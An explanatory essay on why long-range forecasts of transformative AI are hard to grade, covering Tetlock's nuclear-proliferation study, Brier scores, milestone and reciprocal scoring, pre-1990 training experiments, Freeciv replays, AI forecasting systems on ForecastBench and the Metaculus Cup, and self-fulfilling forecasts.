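Tetlock and his co-authors chose questions that forecasters had a realistic chance of answering correctly. They looked for variables that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years and whose causes researchers have studied. They left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was too obvious. They acknowledge that their results came from easy questions in a calm period of history.

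Transformative AI has no comparable base rate, because forecasters disagree about which past changes to count. It also depends on quantities that can grow several-fold in a year, whereas most countries' borders and nuclear status stay the same for decades. Forecasters who predict no change in such slow-moving variables are usually right, and the hard part is finding the exceptions.

The nuclear specialists' skill may not be much use for AI either. A Brier score can be split into calibration and a part that measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Specialists beat non-specialists by 0.023 overall, and 0.022 of that came from the second part. They knew, for example, that Pakistan was a more serious candidate than Sweden. Transformative AI arrives only once, so a forecaster has no candidates to sort and needs to get the probability of a single event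 right.

Like nuclear proliferation, AI development depends on large engineering projects with partly visible inputs, so someone who follows those projects closely should know more than an outsider. But by 1988 five countries had openly built nuclear weapons, so specialists knew what a successful programme required. Nobody knows what it takes to build AGI, and researchers disagree about whether scaling up current systems will be enough. The study shows that useful forecasts 25 years ahead are possible on some subjects, but it gives little indication of whether AI is one of them.

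### How little one outcome can settle

The outcome of an AI forecast may not reveal much about the forecaster, even once the forecast date arrives. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 5 to 1 (0.5/0.1), and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 1.8 to 1 (0.9/0.5).

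A reader who had trusted both equally would then consider whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability 83% likely to be the better forecaster if AI arrived, and 64% likely if it didn't. This assumes that the two forecasts are the only possibilities. A reader who had trusted the 10% forecaster ten times as much would still favour them by 2 to 1 after AI arrived. Forecasters are even harder to tell apart when their forecasts are closer. If the two people had said 50% and 40%, neither result would change the odds between them by more than a factor of 1.25.

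If one forecaster always says 50% and another always says 10%, a long enough series of independent questions would show which is more accurate. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the right forecaster would take about nine questions on average if the true chance is 50%, and about thirteen if it is 10%. But the arrival of transformative AI is only one question. Asking about 2035, 2040 and 2045 doesn't make it three independent questions, because a single breakthrough would change all the answers.

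The nuclear war forecasts are a real example. The nuclear specialists scored better than the others because they gave lower probabilities and no one used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Twenty-five years without a nuclear war don't show that the specialists were right. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war in that period.

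### Scoring forecasters on milestones

The most obvious way to avoid waiting is to score forecasters on earlier events that bear on the distant one. Two people who disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2040 could both forecast whether AI will complete month-long software projects unaided by 2029. If the optimist says 60% and the sceptic says 20%, success favours the optimist by 3 to 1 and failure favours the sceptic by 2 to 1. Several milestones like this could provide more evidence than the final outcome, if they don't all depend on the same technical advance.

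People can explain away an awkward result unless they have said beforehand what it would mean. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want opponents in the debate about long-range forecasting to design studies together and state in advance how much each possible result would change their minds. Reviewers would mark down anyone who went back on these statements without offering a new, testable explanation. People who disagree about AI could use the same procedure for milestones.

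The main weakness is that skill at forecasting milestones may not carry over to long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about 2100. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on whether AI will score above 90% on a particular test but poorly calibrated on when it will reach human-level general intelligence. A sceptic may also accept that AI will complete month-long projects and still doubt that this will lead to transformation.

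AI milestones can also lose their meaning before the forecast date. When MMLU, the multiple-choice test in the 2022 tournament, appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts. But Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions may have been in its training data. A forecast of 86% would have been accurate, but it would be less clear what the score meant for the arrival of AGI. Secret or newly written questions reduce this problem.

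### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without needing to know the outcome. Organisers form two groups of capable forecasters, keep them apart and ask both for the chance of, say, transformative AI by 2045. They reward each person for how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If that median is 30%, someone who said 28% earns nearly the full reward and someone who said 60% earns much less. The participants can't coordinate, so their best strategy is usually to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, which means studying the evidence themselves.

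The organisers of the 2022 tournament used rewards of this kind for questions about the distant future, but experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely when it ended. The people most worried about AI also misjudged everyone else's views, so even capable forecasters may find it hard to predict what others think.

A more serious problem is that reciprocal scoring rewards people for making the same mistake as others. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI an average chance of 2.3% of winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025. If reciprocal scoring had used that average as the target, anyone who answered 2.3% would have earned the full reward, and a participant who expected AI to win and said so would have earned less. AI has since won gold, which gives the 2.3% forecast a Brier score of 0.95.

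Organisers can test the method on short-range questions by scoring some people on the outcome and others on the other group's median, then comparing the two groups' accuracy. Success would show that the rewards make people careful, but it would not rule out a shared error about 2045. Forecasters made that kind of error about AI after 2022.

### Models that know only the past

Astral Codex Ten describes a "dream experiment" in which a researcher removes all knowledge of modern events from an AI model and asks it to forecast them. For example, the researcher could train a model only on text written before 1990 and ask it thousands of questions about the years up to 2015. Because the answers are already known, the researcher could grade a 25-year forecast in an afternoon.

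This would also separate the effect of the method from that of the person using it, which the historical record seldom allows, as Muehlhauser found. A researcher could tell one copy of the model to start from base rates and another to reason from how the particular case works, then compare their forecasts on the same questions.

AI forecasting companies already run similar experiments over shorter periods. They give their systems snapshots of past data and rerun old questions with different instructions, according to Hindustan Times. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, explains that the results are hard to trust because a model may have seen the answer in training, or a search may return an article written after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. One test found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend they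 didn't know the outcomes. In another case, a system narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, but an informal check on different questions did not reproduce the result.

Training a model only on old text would avoid the need for it to ignore later events, but researchers would still have to keep later material out of the training data. A scanned book from 1960, for example, may have an introduction from 2005. There is also much less text from before 1990, so the model might forecast badly because it was less capable. Question writers would know what had happened, and would be tempted to ask about the internet and forget technologies that never arrived.

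The thousands of answers would also cover the same 25 years. A model that failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union would get many related questions wrong at once, so researchers would need to use several starting dates to learn how reliable a method is. Even a good result would show only how accurately a model forecasts with that method, and people might do better or worse with it.

### Worlds that can be replayed

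Researchers can rerun a simulation from the same starting point to see how likely an event was, which they can't do with real history because it happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, for this purpose, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Suppose a researcher saves a game and asks forecasters for the chance that one country will conquer its neighbour within a hundred turns. The researcher then replays the saved game 1,000 times, and the country conquers its neighbour in 300 of the replays. The true chance is about 30%, give or take a percentage point or two, so a forecast of 60% was too high. If the researcher had played the game only once and the neighbour had been conquered, a forecast of 60% would have looked better than one of 30%.

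The researcher can also test causal forecasts, which governments often need most, by loading the saved game, changing one thing and replaying it. In the real world, a forecaster can say that a recession is more likely if a certain party wins an election, but that may be only because voters choose that party when the economy is already in trouble. In the game, the researcher can change the winner and leave everything else alone.

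About a year before the post, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event happens first. The systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. The game Freeciv can be used to measure how much accuracy falls between ordinary, conditional and causal questions. The loss may be similar in the real world, even though the game is far simpler.

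Freeciv is less helpful for judging forecasts of transformative AI, because its programmers decided in advance which technologies exist and what each one does. Tetlock and colleagues suggest more realistic simulations of battlefields and financial markets, which would show whether forecasters can tell a system that tends to settle down from one in which small changes can grow into large ones. That skill matters for AI, since forecasters disagree about whether AI-driven research will run into bottlenecks or keep accelerating. But the simulation's behaviour would depend on its builders' assumptions about that question.

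### AI systems as forecasters

All these experiments would be cheaper if AI systems could do the forecasting, and by late 2026 they were very good at short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, which combines questions about data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A system built by Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

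In September an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours building the winning AI, according to Hindustan Times.

The claim that AI systems match superforecasters is still uncertain. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare those predictions with the ones AI systems made on different questions two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters usually work in teams, but in 2024 they worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

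*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's team of top human forecasters beat a team of the best bots by a wide margin in all four quarterly comparisons. But the last comparison covered the second quarter of 2025, and the bots have improved a great deal since then. A human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes in *Telling the Future* (2026) that he used to doubt AI forecasting systems but now thinks they are close to human performance. He still compares their tournament wins to exhibition matches, and *Hindustan Times* notes that the people who enter the Metaculus Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

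It is also unclear how much the systems add to what other people already think. On ForecastBench's market questions, participants can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculates that by 11 August none of 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. A system can therefore match a superforecaster's score by staying close to the market price, without any insight of its own.

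Prices are much less useful for long-range questions, because few people will tie up money in a bet for decades. AI forecasting systems haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over such long periods. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the benchmark's resolved questions are its shortest-range ones. A forecaster at Mantic, a company that builds these systems, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead.

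The systems' strengths also seem better suited to short-range questions. Telling the Future attributes their success mainly to speed, which lets them support almost every step of a forecast with base rates and detailed research. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. For transformative AI in 2040, the most important facts can't be found in an obscure document, and there is no agreed base rate. On questions about AI, the systems did no better than people and, like people, rated AI as unlikely to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

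### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change the event it predicts, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about the number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry then used it to plan research and investment, and companies that fell behind its pace expected to lose to competitors. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

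Transistor costs were among the most predictable in Farmer and Lafond's data, perhaps partly because the industry was working towards a published target. A forecaster can still rely on such a trend while companies keep aiming for the target, but it is weaker evidence that technologies without a shared target will improve as smoothly.

Predictions that AI will soon transform the economy can attract the money and researchers that bring it about sooner. Predictions of slow progress can have the opposite effect. A bold forecast may come true because its author understood the technology well or because the author persuaded investors to pay for it, and its Brier score would be the same either way.

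A successful warning can look like a bad forecast because it prevents the event it predicts. Suppose an analyst gives a 40% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030, and a government responds with safety rules that cut the chance to 5%. If no accident happens, the analyst's Brier score is 0.16, while a sceptic who had said 5% scores 0.0025. The sceptic looks far more accurate, even though the analyst may have been right about the danger and a government that believed the sceptic would have left it in place.

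The analyst could avoid this by making two conditional forecasts, 40% without the rules and 5% with them. If the government passes the rules, a grader can score the 5% forecast but not the 40% forecast that persuaded the government, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules.

Researchers could also keep forecasts secret until the outcome is known. Tetlock's 1997 participants answered anonymously in a small study, so their answers are very unlikely to have affected North Korea's nuclear programme. But a secret forecast of transformative AI would not help anyone prepare for it.

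AI forecasting may make forecasts harder to grade, because people are already acting on the systems' predictions. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic's co-founder says customers use its system when making trading decisions, and a co-founder of another company, Preseen, expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon. Other AI systems read the prices in those markets before making their own forecasts. If many systems agree, a grader will struggle to tell whether they reached their conclusion independently or copied it from one another through the market.
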